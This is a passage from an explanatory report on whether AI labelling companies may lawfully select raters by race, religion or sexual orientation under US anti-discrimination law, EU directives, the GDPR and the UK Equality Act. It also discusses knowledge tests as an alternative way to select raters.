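Federal agencies now read these laws strictly. In the EEOC's view, a decision can be unlawful if race or sex motivated it even in part. *7 tips for employers about DEI programs*, advice from the law firm Constangy on the agency's position, adds that an employer can't defend such a decision by citing a desire for diversity. Fisher Phillips' *EEOC Issues Guidance on Unlawful Workplace DEI Programs* quotes a passage that rules out "perceived operational benefits or customer/client preference" as reasons for decisions motivated by race. Better labels would presumably count as an operational benefit, and an AI company's request for Black raters as a client preference.

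McDermott's *Ensuring Lawful DEI Practices* advises employers to be careful when clients ask about the demographics of the people working on their projects. A customer who orders a matched panel from a labelling contractor is making that kind of request.

In *Reminder of Title VII Obligations Related to DEI Initiatives*, EEOC chair Lucas (2026) told hundreds of the largest American employers that the commission had regained its quorum in October 2025 and could again bring large cases. Lucas also cited Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services, a unanimous 2025 Supreme Court decision confirming that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally. Covert (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Wants to Make It Easier for White Men to Sue* that the EEOC was moving in June 2026 to rescind a rule that had hindered claims of discrimination against white men.

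Employers accused of favouring people by race can face legal action, as two events in November 2026 show. The defence company Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle allegations that a bonus programme discriminated against white workers (Miller, 2026, *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5M to resolve racial bias claims against white workers*). The EEOC went to court to get the records of a law fellowship that it suspects of selecting people by race, colour and national origin (Ward, 2026, *EEOC sues for documents from law firm internship program*).

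These actions don't settle what the law means. Lucas describes the EEOC's guidance as non-binding. The Department of Justice has issued similar guidance, and Advancing Justice – AAJC's *What You Need to Know* (2025) presents civil rights groups' reply that courts have the final word on federal statutes. The EEOC also files few cases. Littler (2026), a law firm, counted about 97 lawsuits over substantive issues nationwide in the year to September 2026. Since the agency's main statute doesn't cover contractors, a crowd platform probably faces more legal risk from private suits under Section 1981 than from the EEOC.

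Many university labs also depend on federal grants, and a lab that recruited only Black raters could put its grant at risk even if nobody sued it. In the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), the attorney general criticises earlier governments for tolerating discrimination because of its "purportedly benign" aims. Vought (2025), in *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination*, sent that guidance to every federal department and wrote that the government would stop funding programmes that violate anti-discrimination law.

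### Paid studies and ongoing work

Title VII probably doesn't cover a research participant who completes a single paid study. But Section 1981 may still apply, because it has no exception for research and a promise of about $7 for 50 ratings looks like a contract. No court seems to have decided whether a study may limit paid places by race.

The researchers' best argument is that comparing in-group and out-group raters requires recruiting both. This applies well to Goyal and colleagues' study, in which all three pools of raters labelled the same comments. The argument is much weaker for a project that hires only in-group raters, and it no longer applies once a study becomes a regular supply of training labels.

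A safer design would open the task to everyone, assign posts at random, make the question about race optional and compare the ratings by race afterwards. But it would cost more, because in a pool that is 13.4% Black, getting ten Black raters for each post would take about 75 raters, while a matched study could make the same comparison with 20.

### The European exception for job requirements

European Union law has an exception for race that American law lacks. Two directives from 2000 prohibit discrimination at work. One covers race and ethnic origin, and the other covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Both let member states allow employers to treat people differently because of such a characteristic if it is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", the employer's aim is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate to that aim. A later directive has a similar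 rule for sex.

In Bougnaoui (2017), a French technology company had dismissed an engineer because a customer didn't want her to wear a headscarf. The EU's Court of Justice held that a job requirement related to religion must come from the nature of the work or its context, and that a customer's preference can't create one. If an AI company asked for Muslim raters, the labelling company would have to show that the task itself needed them.

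It would also have to show that less exclusionary methods, such as testing candidates or explaining unfamiliar terms to outsiders, wouldn't work. That would probably be too hard to show if raters were matched to every item about their group, but it might be possible if they were matched only to posts with reclaimed slurs. Even then, the low agreement among in-group raters on such posts would weaken the argument. No European court has considered the question.

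Freelance raters may have protection too. In J.K. v TP (2023), a Polish broadcaster stopped giving work to a self-employed video editor who had published a song in support of same-sex couples. The Court of Justice applied the directive to the editor's contracts but limited this protection to genuine work within a fairly stable relationship. A rater who labels posts for the same platform every week seems likely to qualify, while someone who takes part in one study may not.

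The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 has its own version of the exception, which lets an employer require a protected characteristic, including race, if the work needs it and the requirement is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act covers employees and people who contract to do work personally, but how it applies to crowd raters is untested.

### Asking about identity in Europe

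An EU company that could lawfully match raters would still need a lawful way to use data about their identities. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data revealing ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. It doesn't cover gender, so a team can select women far more easily than it can select lesbians. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveals sexual orientation indirectly. A record that a rater belongs to an LGBTQ pool would therefore be covered even if it didn't state the rater's sexuality.

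Explicit consent is the obvious exception, but people must give it freely and be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. Raters who depend on a platform for income are in much the same position, even if they are self-employed. Their consent would be more clearly free if those who declined got equally well-paid work on other posts. A separate exception covers scientific research, but it needs a basis in EU or national law, and a company labelling data for a product would struggle to use it.

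Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, bars digital labour platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other traits. A platform couldn't guess from a rater's name that she was Muslim and then send her posts about Muslims. The article doesn't prohibit asking her religion, although the GDPR would still apply to her answer. The directive also gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

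Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having implemented the directive, while France was still drafting its law. A Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), also lists Lithuania. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that Germany's upper house of parliament had recently asked the government to produce a bill. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so for now the protection against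 inference depends heavily on where a rater lives.

As originally passed, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and only when other data wouldn't do. An ordinary toxicity classifier usually isn't a high-risk system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems, so a team that wants to rely on it should check the wording now in force. Even a wider permission would cover only the use of data, and wouldn't authorise a company to turn away workers because of their religion.

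### Choosing raters by what they know

Selecting raters by knowledge is much safer in both legal systems. The judges in Ferrill's case wrote that Parker could lawfully have assigned calls by accent, speech pattern or dialect, but not by race. A labelling team could similarly test whether candidates understand African American English and hire anyone who passes.

Suppose 80% of Black candidates and 20% of others pass such a test. If the pool is 13.4% Black, about 38% of those who pass will be Black. Five raters drawn from those who pass would have a Black majority 29% of the time, compared with 2% for five drawn from the original pool. The team would achieve this without asking anyone's race, and the raters who aren't Black would also have shown that they understood the dialect.

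A test like this can still lead to a legal challenge if the raters are employees. The EEOC traditionally treats a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign, and a 20% pass rate is a quarter of an 80% one. The employer would then have to show that the test measured something the job required, which should be fairly easy when the job is to interpret that dialect. Contractors couldn't bring this kind of claim under Section 1981, which covers only intentional discrimination.

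Selecting by experience is riskier, because the Department of Justice's guidance treats requirements such as "lived experience" as unlawful proxies if an organisation uses them to favour a race. A team that chose a question because Black candidates would answer it well, rather than because the answer mattered for the work, might be discriminating intentionally, and its emails about that choice could become evidence.

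Asking raters about their experience can also reveal the identity that a team was trying not to record. Someone who reports years of abuse for being Muslim has very probably disclosed her religion, so in Europe Article 9 would apply to her answer. Asking her what a coded phrase means reveals much less.
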